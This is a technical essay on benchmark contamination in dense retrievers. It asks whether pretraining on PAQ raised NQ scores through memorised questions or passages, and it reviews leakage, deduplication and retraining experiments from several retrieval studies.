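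The same check fails on HumanEval, their other benchmark. StarCoderBase had seen 31 of the 164 exercises and solved 64.5% of them, compared with 22.6% of the rest. But the Pile contained matches for 16 of the same 31, so a model trained on the Pile isn't a clean reference. If such a model also does well on the 31, they may be easy, or it may have memorised them too. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the benefit of similar training data is independent of difficulty, which their evidence supports for MBPP but doesn't settle for HumanEval.

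Some of the perfect matches are also doubtful. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the last digit of a number, and the answer is `n % 10`. The search matched it to a program that computes `b << 1`, which has the same structure but is a different operation. Errors like this put unfamiliar exercises in the familiar group, which tends to make the effect of familiarity look smaller.

This approach carries over easily to retrievers. BM25 needs no training, so it cannot have memorised PAQ. Oğuz and colleagues report that it has a correct passage in the top 20 for 59.1% of NQ questions. A researcher can take the 780 questions the baseline misses and count how many BM25 retrieves a correct passage for at each distance. If BM25 also succeeds on more of the questions closest to a pretraining question, those questions are probably easier to begin with. However, the questions that are easy for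 BM25 differ from those that are easy for DPR, so it would be sensible to add a neural retriever trained on data unrelated to PAQ or NQ, such as the Bing queries in MS MARCO.

### What later studies add

The models that Riddell and colleagues tested are well out of date, and later work has made their approach look harder to apply. Every MBPP exercise has a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, so there are no unseen exercises for comparison. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. This is direct evidence of the confounding that Riddell and colleagues worried about, because the site's difficulty ratings come from human contestants and can't reflect what a model has memorised.

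*BenchMarker* (2026) likewise reports that contaminated multiple-choice questions are easier. But its difficulty estimates come from the results of language models that may have been trained on the questions. Contamination could have made the questions look easy, or easy questions could be more common online.

Clean reference models have also become scarce. Xiao and Cheng looked for models released too early to have trained on each of 11 benchmarks. In a collection of 12 models, they found none for nine of the benchmarks. A larger collection of 69 models included a few, but they were old and weak. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the estimated effect of exposure changed from positive to negative when they averaged the items differently. This is a reason not to use a retriever much worse than the baseline as the only measure of difficulty.

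Xiao and Cheng instead reword each test item. A model that memorised the original should do worse on the paraphrase, and popularity cannot explain the drop because the topic and answer stay the same. Rewording can make an item harder for any model, so they subtracted the drop for a clean model. On HellaSwag, a benchmark that tests choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. After the correction, models deliberately trained on the test items showed a drop of 18.7 points, while models trained only on the legitimate training set showed essentially none.

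A researcher could reword every test question so that it is far from any question in PAQ, then compare how much each retriever's score falls. A larger fall for the pretrained retriever would be good evidence that it relied on familiar wording. The researcher could conclude much less from an equal fall, because a retriever may recognise a memorised question in new words. Similarly, Xiao and Cheng's method missed every model that had trained on the paraphrases instead of the originals.

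These comparisons work around the lack of random assignment to the near and distant groups. Retraining without the duplicates is the stronger control because it changes the training data directly. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) used this control for automatic scores of image captions.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, adding test items to the pretraining data of small code models. They repeated each experiment five times. After full fine-tuning, the contaminated models did not score significantly higher than clean ones. Without any fine-tuning, the contaminated GPT-2 models scored significantly higher, by 16% to 66%, on one measure of translating code between programming languages. A little fine-tuning reduced this advantage but did not remove it. Full fine-tuning had apparently overwritten most of the benefit.

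The effects of pretraining on PAQ may last longer, since it uses the same task as fine-tuning, while these code models were pretrained to predict missing or upcoming tokens. But given this result, the test could also compare the PAQ retriever's gain rates before and after fine-tuning on NQ, which would take little extra work. If the gain rate rises steeply near PAQ before fine-tuning and is flat afterwards, the retriever probably memorised PAQ questions, but this memorisation contributed little to the final score.

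## When the passage was memorised and not the question

Edit distance and judgements of meaning compare a test question only with other questions, so they cannot detect passage memory. Passage memory occurs when training on a question about one fact in a passage makes that passage easier to find for a question about another fact in it.

Oğuz and colleagues tested only whether the gains came from memorising the relevant passages for PAQ questions that overlap with test questions. If the retriever learned a passage from questions that don't overlap, their analysis would count the benefit as general improvement.

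### How one question helps another

Suppose, as a simplification, that training could adjust each passage's vector directly. For a question with vector $\mathbf{q}$, a training step of size $\eta$ would change the gold passage's vector $\mathbf{p}$ by

$$\Delta \mathbf{p} = \eta\,(1-\pi)\,\mathbf{q}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the retriever currently gives the gold passage, which is the fraction inside the logarithm of the training loss. The passage moves towards the question, and moves furthest when the retriever was doing badly. The score of any other question $\mathbf{q}'$ for the same passage then changes by

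$$\mathbf{q}' \cdot \Delta\mathbf{p} = \eta\,(1-\pi)\,\mathbf{q}' \cdot \mathbf{q}$$

The second question benefits if its vector points in a similar direction to the first question's. "Which actor played sauron" and "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings" have no words in common, so they are ten word edits apart, but a retriever may well give them similar vectors because both are about the same films.

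Pretraining moves the embeddings of wrong passages away from the question's embedding. Oğuz and colleagues used an existing DPR model to choose difficult wrong passages for pretraining, so a passage with no PAQ questions of its own may still have appeared as a wrong answer. That would tend to make the passage harder to retrieve.

All passages share one encoder, so training on one actor's biography may also improve the vectors of biographies that the retriever never trained on. A change in the passage vectors can therefore come from memorising particular passages or from learning to represent passages better in general.

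### What the passage encoder learns

Sciavolino and colleagues wrote questions from Wikidata using fixed patterns such as "Where was [name] born?". A retriever trained on NQ generally did better on subjects that appeared in NQ's training questions than on randomly chosen subjects of similar popularity. This suggests that it remembered something about particular subjects.

They then trained the retriever further on up to 8,000 questions of a single pattern, making sure the facts in the training and test questions had no words in common. They also tried updating only one of the two encoders. The table shows the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20.

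| Further training | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| Question encoder only | 45.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| Passage encoder only | 72.8% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| Both encoders | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.0% |

Almost all of the improvement on birthplaces and headquarters was possible without changing the question encoder. The test subjects were new, so most of the improvement did not come from memorising their passages. Before the extra training, the vectors for passages that answer birthplace questions were bunched together. Afterwards they were more spread out, which makes it easier to pick the right passage.

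False near matches can still improve a retriever's accuracy. A PAQ question that asks for someone else's birthplace differs from the test question only in the name, but remembering it doesn't help because it doesn't contain the answer. Training on birthplace questions about other people still raised accuracy from 25% to 74%. The exact wording mattered little, since training on "What is the birthplace of [name]?" worked just as well (74.7%). A high gain rate close to PAQ can therefore come from practice on a type of question, even if the retriever remembers none of the individual questions.

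The improvement was also quite specific. Training on birthplaces alone lowered the retriever's score on NQ from 80.1% to 62.8%.

### How many gold passages PAQ covered

PAQ's questions came from 10 million of Wikipedia's 21 million passages. A random selection of that size would include about half of the gold passages for NQ's test questions, but the true share is probably much higher because PAQ's passage selector was trained on NQ.

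Lewis and colleagues report that 90.2% of the answers in NQ's validation set also occur as answers in PAQ. This is only a rough guide to how many passages PAQ covered. "England" is the answer to many questions, so its presence in PAQ is weak evidence that PAQ covered a particular passage. PAQ may also cover the gold passage, but with a question about something else in it.

PAQ and the NQ retrieval benchmark divide Wikipedia into the same 100-word passages, so a program can count exactly how many gold passages were the source of a PAQ question. This is much simpler than searching for similar questions. However, Recall@20 usually accepts any passage that contains the answer, and the same fact often appears on several pages. When a retriever succeeds on a question whose gold passage was not a PAQ source, the passage it found may still have been one, which is worth checking.

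Lewis and colleagues also show that a model can retain some of PAQ's content after fine-tuning on NQ. They trained closed-book models, which answer from memory without searching any text. On NQ test questions where neither the question nor the answer appeared in NQ's training set, a model trained only on NQ answered 0.8% correctly. Training on PAQ raised this to 9.4%, and fine-tuning on NQ afterwards lowered it to 7.5%. Looking up answers in PAQ gave 26.0% on the same questions, so the model had stored only part of PAQ's content, even after 70 passes over the data. Oğuz and colleagues used at most ten passes, though their retriever only had to recognise the right passage, not produce an answer.

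### Splitting the gains into four cells

The obvious check is to sort test questions both by whether PAQ contains a similar question and by whether it contains the gold passage. *MS MARCO Web Search* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sorted a benchmark this way. It took training data from nine months of Bing searches and test data from the next three, and counted the test pairs whose query or clicked document also appeared in the training set.

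| | Document seen in training | New document |
|---|---|---|
| **Query seen in training** | 82 | 178 |
| **New query** | 1,468 | 7,646 |

Of the 9,374 pairs, 260 have a repeated query and 1,550 have a repeated document. A check for repeated queries alone would miss 95% of the pairs with repeated documents, because their queries are new. Chen and colleagues separated the data by time to keep the overlap small, so the overlap between PAQ and NQ is probably much larger. They propose using the four categories to assess memory and generalisation, but report retrieval scores only for the test set as a whole.

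For PAQ, each cell allows different explanations of a gain:

| | Similar question in PAQ | No similar question in PAQ |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold passage in PAQ** | Remembered question, remembered passage or better retrieval | Remembered passage or better retrieval |
| **Gold passage not in PAQ** | Practice on the question pattern, the same fact on another page or better retrieval | Better retrieval |

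"In PAQ" here means that at least one PAQ question came from the passage. As before, the figure to compare is the gain rate:

- If the rate is similar in all four cells, the improvement is probably general, or at least doesn't depend on particular questions and passages.
- If it is high only in the top left, the retriever probably remembered links between questions and passages.
- If it is high across the top row, passage memory is the likeliest explanation.
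- If it is high down the left column, similar questions helped even without the gold passage, through practice on the pattern or through another page with the same fact.

The following invented counts continue the earlier example, in which the pretrained retriever gained 168 of the 780 questions that the baseline missed. "Similar" means within three words.

| | Similar question in PAQ | No similar question in PAQ | Both |
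|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold passage in PAQ** | 80 of 330 (24%) | 72 of 300 (24%) | 152 of 630 (24%) |
| **Gold passage not in PAQ** | 4 of 30 (13%) | 12 of 120 (10%) | 16 of 150 (11%) |
| **Both** | 84 of 360 (23%) | 84 of 420 (20%) | 168 of 780 (22%) |

Edit distance can measure only what is in the bottom row, where the gain rate is nearly flat and similar questions seem to account for only 12 of the 168 gains. But the rate is more than twice as high for the 630 questions whose gold passage was in PAQ. At the lower rate of 11%, the retriever would have gained about 67 of them instead of 152. Passages in PAQ would then account for about 85 gains, or half the total.

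A real result like this would still need careful interpretation. The difference between 24% and 11% has a margin of error of about six points, and questions about the passages missing from PAQ may be harder, because the selector ranked those passages low. Sorting by the number of PAQ questions per passage would help, because a retriever that has memorised passages should gain more from a passage paired with ten questions in pretraining than from one paired with two. Counting the lost questions in each cell would also help, because the bottom row may contain more losses than the top if pretraining pushed some passages away from questions on their subjects.

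### Training on only part of a collection

Passage memory can help only with passages that were in the training data, so training a retriever on a small part of a collection is a good way to test how much that memory matters. Oğuz and colleagues found that a random sample of 1 million PAQ questions was enough to improve the NQ score. A passage with the average of six or seven PAQ questions has about a 10% chance of appearing in such a sample, and one with 20 questions has about a 27% chance. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than passage memory, unless the gains were concentrated on the few passages in the sample. The same retrievers would suit the four-cell check, because random sampling determined which of PAQ's passages they saw.

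Ma, Korotkov and colleagues (2020), in *Zero-shot Neural Passage Retrieval via Domain-targeted Synthetic Question Generation*, tested whether a retriever trained on synthetic questions had merely memorised the document collection. They trained a question generator on 2 million question-answer pairs from web forums, then used it to write questions about abstracts of medical papers. They generated questions for random subsets of the abstracts and tested each resulting retriever on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

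Accuracy peaked when they used 20% of the documents, which included 21% of the passages that answer the test questions. They argue that a retriever relying on memorised passages would have done best with all the documents. This is good evidence that the retriever's accuracy didn't come mainly from memorised passages. The forum data also makes it unlikely that the generator had learned to imitate BioASQ.

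Many more than 21% of the questions may have had a relevant passage in the sample, though, because BioASQ questions often have several. If each question had five, sampled independently, the share would be 69%. Ma and colleagues also suggest that a fifth of the documents covers most of the subjects people commonly discuss, so the retriever could have learned about the right diseases and drugs from other abstracts. That would be a broader kind of memory than remembering particular passages. Their results are for the test set as a whole, so they don't show whether accuracy was higher on the passages in the sample.

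Another of their comparisons shows that training on the passages isn't enough. They trained a retriever on 90.5 million pairs of sentences and the abstracts they came from. It scored 9.3 out of 100 on mean average precision, which measures how near the top a system ranks the relevant passages. A retriever trained on the question-answer pairs from the forums, without any pairs from the medical collection, scored 17.8, and the one trained on generated questions scored 32.5. All three started from BioBERT, a version of BERT already pretrained on biomedical text. Training a retriever on a collection's own passages apparently helps only when the questions are realistic.

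The PAQ retriever that Sciavolino and colleagues trained is even stronger evidence. They used only 70,000 PAQ questions, each from a different passage, so the questions covered less than 1% of the passages used to build PAQ. The retriever still beat their NQ-trained one by 14 points on the Wikidata questions. Very few of the passages it had to find can have been among those 70,000, so memory of them cannot plausibly explain the lead. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, because NQ's training set is a similar size. The PAQ questions probably helped more because they covered more varied subjects.

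Sciavolino and colleagues also froze each retriever's passage vectors and trained a separate question encoder for each pattern. Scores rose to 68.4% with PAQ's passage vectors and 61.6% with NQ's, so PAQ seems to have produced better passage vectors in general. This makes a general improvement much more credible, but it doesn't rule out passage memory in the 2021 retriever, which trained on nearly a thousand times as many questions.

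### KILT shares its passages with PAQ

Oğuz and colleagues cite two benchmarks as evidence of a general improvement. One of them, KILT, includes tasks such as checking claims, filling in facts about named subjects and finding material for a conversation. Many of its queries look nothing like PAQ questions, so memorising PAQ questions would help little with them.

Remembered passages could help a great deal, though. In *Multi-task Retrieval for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*, all the tasks share one snapshot of Wikipedia, which Maillard, Karpukhin and colleagues (2021) cut into 36 million passages. The boundaries differ from those of PAQ's passages, but much of the text must be the same.

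The comparison is also uneven because Oğuz and colleagues did not train a matching retriever without PAQ for KILT. They compared theirs with the multi-task retriever from Maillard and colleagues, a single DPR model trained on all the tasks together. The scores in the table are R-precision, the share of the top $R$ results that annotators marked as relevant, where $R$ is the number of passages they marked for that query. When a query has one relevant passage, only the top result counts.

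| KILT task | Multi-task retriever | PAQ-pretrained retriever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot relation extraction | 54.1 | 73.3 | 19.2 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 52.1 | 61.4 | 9.3 |
| T-REx (filling in facts) | 61.4 | 68.4 | 7.0 |
| TriviaQA | 34.2 | 38.9 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | 41.0 | 44.6 | 3.6 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversation) | 24.6 | 26.5 | 1.9 |
| NQ | 40.1 | about 41 | about 1 |

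The last row is calculated from the published average of 50.6. Scores improved least on NQ, the benchmark whose questions PAQ's most resemble, which is further evidence against remembered questions as the main explanation. PAQ helped most on tasks about named subjects, which could be because the retriever memorised passages or because it learned better passage vectors.

About two fifths of the total improvement came from zero-shot relation extraction, where the query always contains the title of the right page. Maillard and colleagues call this task trivial, and a retriever they trained on it alone scored 78.8, higher than the PAQ retriever, so the multi-task retriever was easy to beat there. *Improving Multitask Retrieval by Promoting Task Specialization* (2023) points out that specialised retrievers did better than the multi-task retriever on five of KILT's eight tasks. The KILT results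 are good evidence that PAQ pretraining helps with different kinds of query, but not that it helps with unfamiliar passages.

### MS MARCO uses other passages

MS MARCO is the cleaner test because its passages come from the web. Microsoft lists 8,841,823 of them. Some are presumably from Wikipedia or copied from it, which a researcher could check by searching for long stretches of shared text.

The score is MRR@10, or mean reciprocal rank. If the first relevant passage for question $i$ is at rank $r_i$, the question earns $1/r_i$, or nothing if the rank is below tenth place. The score is the average over all $N$ questions:

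$$\text{MRR@10} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,r_i \leq 10}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The retriever scores 1 on a question when its highest-ranked relevant passage comes first, a half when it comes second and a tenth when it comes tenth. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the MSMARCO Passage Collection* (2021) notes that most questions have only one passage marked relevant, so the score mostly depends on how high the retriever ranks that passage.

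With BERT-base, PAQ pretraining raised MRR@10 from 29.0 to 31.4 on a 100-point scale. Moving 2.4% of the questions from outside the top ten to first place would produce the same gain, as would moving 4.8% from second to first. The gain is modest, but memorisation of Wikipedia passages is unlikely to explain much of it.

A bigger problem is that apparently only the pretrained retrievers had a second round of training, with harder wrong passages. On MS MARCO, ANCE, an earlier retriever that also trained on such passages but not on PAQ, scored 33.0 with RoBERTa-base, while the PAQ-pretrained RoBERTa-base retriever scored 32.3. On NQ, the PAQ-pretrained retriever did better than ANCE, with a Recall@20 of 84.0% against 81.9%. Oğuz and colleagues describe ANCE's method as the one most similar to theirs, but the two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that PAQ contributed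 nothing on MS MARCO. Still, the extra round could account for much of the published gain, and measuring how much would require a baseline with the same two rounds.

Another experiment on MS MARCO suggests that training can help a retriever much more on its training questions than on new questions about the same topics. *Are We There Yet?* (2022) describes sorting the training questions into 2,000 clusters by topic and training one retriever on a tenth of the clusters and another on the rest. On the training questions from the smaller set of clusters, the first retriever scored 42.9 and the second 30.2. On new questions about the same topics, the first scored 32.1 and the second 33.4, even though the second had never trained on those topics. The second had about nine times as much data, but a retriever trained on all the clusters scored only 33.8, so training on the topics added little. The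 new questions probably had mostly new passages, so the experiment is better evidence about familiarity with topics than with passages.

### Is knowing the passages cheating?

Whether memorising passages is a problem depends on what the developer claims. A company that wants to search its own manuals knows the collection in advance, and its retriever has to encode every passage before anyone asks a question. Training the retriever on questions generated from those passages is a sensible way to prepare, and it requires no access to the questions people will later ask. Ma and colleagues recommend this for specialised collections. A higher score on new questions about the same manuals is then a real improvement, even if it comes entirely from memorising the passages.

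Some retrievers memorise the collection by design. A generative retriever stores it in the model's weights and directly produces the identifier of a suitable document. *Generative Dense Retrieval* (2024) reports that this works well for small collections, but that Recall@100 fell by more than 15% when the collection grew, whereas it fell by at most about 4% for keyword search and ordinary vector search.

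Memorising passages is a problem when the developer claims that the retriever will also do better on other text. Someone who reads that PAQ pretraining adds three points on NQ may want to search legal documents or last week's news, and memorised Wikipedia passages won't help with either. Even a single collection usually changes over time. In *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (2025), the retriever BGE averaged about 73 out of 100 across ten collections, but about 66 on the documents that the study's method flagged as unfamiliar to it. Some drop is expected, because the method selects documents that the retriever is likely to handle badly.

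PAQ is a harder case than the company's manuals because its selector favoured Wikipedia passages like those that answer NQ questions. That preference is useful information about what real users want if they ask about the same things as the people whose queries went into NQ. But if they often ask about the 11 million passages that PAQ left out, the NQ score will overstate how much pretraining helps them, and pretraining may even make their results worse. Developers can show both kinds of user what to expect by reporting the gain separately for passages inside and outside PAQ.

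## Removing the near neighbours and training again

Sorting test questions by distance or by passage can suggest what a retriever memorised, but the groups always differ in other ways too, such as how well known their subjects are. A researcher can avoid this problem by deleting the PAQ questions closest to the test set, pretraining the retriever again and checking whether it still succeeds on the same test questions. If it found the passage about Sala Baker only because it had trained on another question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, it should fail once that question is gone.

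Training on fewer questions may lower the score whichever ones are removed, so the researcher also has to train a retriever with the same number of questions removed at random. The difference in score between this retriever and the one trained without the near neighbours is the effect of the near neighbours. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for PAQ, but several studies have run similar ones on other data.

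Some developers already remove near neighbours from their training data. *LightRetriever* (2025) describes using SimHash, which gives similar texts similar fingerprints, to remove training queries that appear in BEIR's test sets. This makes the benchmark score more trustworthy, but without a second retriever trained on the unfiltered data, it doesn't show how much the copies would have raised the score.

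Comparing existing models is a poor substitute for retraining. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) compares models' scores on English datasets before and after altering the test texts. Models known to have trained on a dataset lost 0.49 points less on it than other models did, although memorisation should have made them lose more. But records of models' training data are incomplete, so some of the other models may have seen the datasets too.

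### Search queries that leaked into training

Robust04 is a benchmark with 250 search topics and a collection of older news and government documents. Developers often train models on MS MARCO and test them on Robust04. MS MARCO has 367,013 queries, and ORCAS, a log of search clicks, later added 10 million more. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) looked for Robust04's topics among these queries and measured how much the overlap helps the models.

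They compared the vectors of queries and topics and kept as a possible match every query with a cosine similarity above 0.91 to a topic's title, its description or one of its reworded variants. In a hand-labelled sample, about 90% of the matches above this threshold were real. Two annotators then checked up to five matches per topic and confirmed a near-duplicate for 172 of the 250 topics, or 69%. Most of these came from ORCAS, since MS MARCO alone had possible matches for only 53 topics.

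Fröbe and colleagues then built three kinds of training set. The first had no leakage. The second included 500 of the confirmed near-duplicates (real leakage), and the third included the test topics themselves, with documents that assessors had judged for the benchmark (test leakage). They added unrelated queries to bring each kind of set to various sizes, and trained every model five times with different random seeds.

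The most accurate model was monoT5, a reranker. A reranker reads the query and a document together, which is too slow for a whole collection, so here it only reordered the top 100 documents from BM25. The score is nDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the relevance grade of the document at rank $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1. A relevant document has a weight of 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3 and about 0.29 at rank 10. The table gives monoT5's scores on Robust04 and on two smaller benchmarks that reuse some of its topics with newer documents.

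| Benchmark | Documents from | No leakage | Real leakage | Test leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 | 1989–1996 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| Common Core 2017 | 1987–2007 | 0.445 | 0.464 | 0.490 |
| Common Core 2018 | 2012–2017 | 0.417 | 0.448 | 0.445 |

On Robust04, real leakage did not help monoT5. It significantly lowered the scores of two of the other four models and raised that of one. One likely reason is that each leaked query was paired with an MS MARCO web document that is not in Robust04's collection, so a model that had memorised the pair could not return the document.

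Fröbe and colleagues suggest the age of the documents as another reason. The MS MARCO documents date from 2018, so training on them may lead a model to rank newer text above articles from the early 1990s. The other two benchmarks fit this explanation, because real leakage helped more where the documents were newer. However, each has only 50 topics, and neither of monoT5's gains from real leakage was statistically significant.

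The result is reassuring about MS MARCO but carries over only partly to PAQ. PAQ's questions came from the same Wikipedia passages that retrievers search in the NQ benchmark, so a near copy of a test question may well come with the passage that answers it, which resembles test leakage.

Even test leakage raised monoT5's score on Robust04 by only 1.7 points out of 100. The training set had just two relevant documents per topic, and nDCG@10 depends on all of the top ten, so memorising them could add little to the score. Leakage could matter more on NQ, where remembering a single passage can raise a question's Recall@20 from 0 to 1.

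In one analysis of monoT5, leaked relevant documents rose by only about 0.3 ranks on average, while leaked non-relevant ones fell by about two. So the model had partly memorised which documents to reject. PAQ pretraining also showed the retriever difficult wrong passages, and remembering those could improve its results even if it didn't remember the right passage.

### Training on similar or dissimilar queries

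Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models*, studied bi-encoders as well as rerankers, so their results are more relevant to PAQ. They first examined the overlap between MS MARCO's half a million training queries and the small, thoroughly annotated test sets of the TREC Deep Learning tracks, two yearly retrieval competitions.

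For the 2019 test set, annotators found a training query with the same intent for 51% of the 43 test queries, and one with a similar intent for another 28%. For the 2020 set, the figures were 37% and 22% of 54 queries. These are probably underestimates, because the annotators saw at most 20 candidates per query.

Passages overlapped even more than queries did. About 79% of the 2019 queries and 76% of the 2020 queries had at least one somewhat relevant passage that was also marked relevant to a training query. The 2020 figure is well above the 59% of queries that had the same or similar intent as a training query, so some queries that look new have relevant passages the retriever has already trained on.

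Zhan and colleagues proposed two ways to measure how much such overlap affects a retriever's scores. The first, ReSTrain, keeps the test set unchanged and builds two training sets of equal size, one from the training queries most similar to the test queries and one from only dissimilar queries. They measured similarity by comparing vectors because this found more of the matches that their annotators confirmed than comparing words did.

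| Training queries | Dense retriever, similar | Dense retriever, dissimilar | Loss | Reranker, similar | Reranker, dissimilar | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 0.617 | 0.529 | 14% | 0.679 | 0.645 | 5% |
| 45,000 | 0.647 | 0.558 | 14% | 0.692 | 0.680 | 2% |
| 200,000 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 11% | 0.709 | 0.705 | 1% |

The dense retriever, a bi-encoder like the one pretrained on PAQ, lost 11% to 14% in nDCG@10 when trained without similar queries, while the reranker lost 1% to 5%. A reranker can compare the words of a query and a passage directly, but a bi-encoder has to encode each one separately, so it seems to depend more on having trained on similar examples. All of Fröbe's models were rerankers, which is another reason not to rely too much on those results.

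However, the two training sets are extremes, and an ordinary training set is a mixture of the two. ReSTrain has no randomly chosen set for comparison, but removing the similar queries from an ordinary training set would probably reduce performance by less than 11%.

The second scheme, ReSTTest, comes closer to the deletion experiment. It sorts all training and test queries into five large clusters by similarity, then trains five models, each without one cluster. Every test query gets a score from the model that never trained on its cluster and from the four that did. On 6,980 MS MARCO queries, leaving out a query's own cluster lowered the dense retriever's MRR@10 by 12%, from 31.3 to 27.7 on a 100-point scale, and the reranker's by 6%.

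### What pretraining does to the loss

Pretraining made the dense retriever much less dependent on similar queries. Zhan and colleagues started it from different language models and measured its recall among the top 100 passages, using 45,000 training queries. The loss on dissimilar queries was:

- 30% with no pretraining at all.
- 14% starting from RoBERTa and 8% starting from BERT.
- 5% starting from coCondenser, a model pretrained for retrieval on Wikipedia.
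- Nothing starting from a version of coCondenser also pretrained on MS MARCO's own passages.

Fine-tuning with harder wrong passages, or on the scores of a stronger model, raised MRR@10, but performance still dropped by 12% to 13% from the familiar to the unfamiliar clusters.

This suggests that pretraining on PAQ improved retrieval in general. But the version of coCondenser that showed no loss had already seen the passages it would have to find, so familiarity with the collection may have made up for the missing queries. If a researcher deletes only the PAQ questions that resemble test questions, the remaining questions about the same passages could make up for the deleted ones in the same way.

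Scores on dissimilar queries also better predict how a retriever will do on other datasets. Zhan and colleagues trained 48 dense retrievers, half on similar queries and half on dissimilar ones, and compared their rankings on the TREC queries with their rankings on 14 BEIR datasets. For NQ, the rank correlation (1 means the same order) was 0.94 with training on dissimilar queries and 0.79 with training on similar ones. For TREC-COVID, a set of medical questions about the pandemic, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.54.

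Dissimilar queries gave the better correlation on nine datasets, with values above 0.7 on all nine. The correlation was weak or negative on the remaining five, most of which require retrieving something other than an ordinary search result, such as a counter-argument.

### How much to remove

In the query-cluster experiment from *Are We There Yet?*, training without a tenth of the 2,000 topic clusters lowered MRR@10 on new questions about the omitted topics by 0.4 points. This drop was much smaller than the one in ReSTTest and was not statistically significant.

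The most likely reason is the amount of data removed around each question. With five clusters, removing one takes out a large region of related subjects. With 2,000, a question about a rare disease may lose its own cluster while questions about similar diseases remain. The effect of a removal therefore depends heavily on its radius, and reporting only one radius can make memory look either important or negligible.

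In the same experiment, a retriever scored 34.6 on the training questions in the removed clusters when its training data included them, and 30.2 when it didn't. This loss of 4.4 points is about ten times the loss on new questions about the same topics. On NQ, 9% of test questions have an exact copy in PAQ. If those copies raised scores on those questions by the same amount, they would add about 0.4 points to the overall score. This estimate is only rough because the measures differ, but it agrees with the earlier finding that exact copies could explain little of the 3.2-point gain.

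The experiment also controls for the amount of data. Training on a random tenth of all the questions gave 31.0 on new questions from the chosen topics. Training on the same number of questions from only those topics gave 32.1, an improvement of 1.1 points.

### Leaks that researchers planted or traced

A researcher can add test questions to the training data instead of removing them. Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney (2024) did this in *Training on the Test Model* using distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's scores. They trained one teacher on MS MARCO and another on MS MARCO plus the judgements of a test set, which made up less than 0.1% of the training examples.

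Contamination raised the teacher's nDCG@10 on TREC-COVID from 59.0 to 74.6 out of 100. Students that were never trained on the test data also improved. When the student was a reranker like the teacher, it gained 5 to 11 points, depending on the distillation method. But on the 2020 TREC queries, the contaminated teacher scored slightly lower than the clean one.

Another of their comparisons shows why a control matters. With one distillation method, leaking the TREC-COVID judgements raised the student's score on TREC-COVID from 60.6 to 65.7. Leaking other test sets also raised it, to 61.2 and 62.3, so up to a third of the 5.1-point gain may have come from having extra, carefully judged data on any topic. On the 2019 TREC queries, leaking the other test sets helped more than leaking the 2019 set itself.

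The result also suggests that deleting near neighbours cannot remove every leak. A language model that writes or judges synthetic questions in effect teaches the retriever, and it may have seen the benchmark. PAQ's models were trained on known question sets, including NQ and TriviaQA, but the training data of newer generators is often unknown.

*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) probably has the most careful audit of leaked queries among controlled studies of embedding models from the past two years. It compares two models trained on different data to find matching problems in a benchmark with 15,000 queries. A word-for-word filter was supposed to keep the benchmark out of the training data, but the better model had still trained on the text of 1,960 queries.

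On the benchmark's easy tier, that model led by 45.3 points in how often it ranked the right problem first. Its lead was 49.8 points on the leaked queries and 44.7 on the 12,760 queries that neither model had trained on. By the study's estimate, contamination accounts for 1.24 points of the overall lead, give or take 0.08, or less than 3% of it, after subtracting what an untrained model scored on the leaked queries. The audit didn't involve retraining, so this estimate relies on the untrained model's score to account for how easy the leaked queries were.

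Deleting overlapping items from the test set takes even less work. In *DenseOn with the LateOn*, Sourty, Chaffin and colleagues (2026) removed every text from BEIR that overlapped with their own training data and compared 13 models before and after. Their bi-encoder, DenseOn, fell from third place to seventh, while LateOn stayed first. LateOn is a late-interaction model, which keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word and so can match finer details. All the late-interaction models kept or improved their rank. Similarly, a late-interaction model lost little on dissimilar queries in Zhan's first scheme.

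This filtering cannot show how much the overlap had raised any score. It removed 88.6% of the NQ collection, because it consists of Wikipedia passages, and a smaller collection is easier to search. All 13 average scores went up. *mDenseOn with the mLateOn*, a post from LightOn, where Sourty and colleagues work, adds that the other developers' models were never checked against their own training data. A change in rank may therefore reflect the new mix of questions as much as memorisation.

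### Which PAQ questions to delete

An experiment on PAQ needs a rule for what counts as a near neighbour. Edit distance alone would miss too many paraphrases, as string filters did for Spiesberger and colleagues. For example, Zhan's study includes the pair "average wedding dress alteration cost" and "average cost for wedding dress alterations", which are four word edits apart even though the shorter query has only five words.

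A reasonable rule would be to delete all exact copies of test questions, along with any near neighbour whose answer matches or overlaps the test question's answer. A near neighbour here is a question that is within three edits of a test question or that a language model classifies as a paraphrase of one. Under this rule, a question about the 1998 World Cup stays in the training data when the test question is about 1994, because the answers differ. Deleting it would remove practice on a pattern, and a fall in the score might then be mistaken for lost memory.

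The language model can use a much looser standard for paraphrases here than when counting them. Wrongly deleting a question does little harm, since the control loses the same number, but a missed paraphrase could preserve the memory that the experiment is meant to remove. Even 1,000 deletions per test question would remove at most 3.6 million questions, less than 6% of PAQ.

Another useful test would be to widen the radius in steps, from exact copies to three edits to paraphrases of any length. If the score fell only at the last step, the retriever would have memorised questions that are far away by edit distance, which would contradict the assumption behind the 2021 argument.

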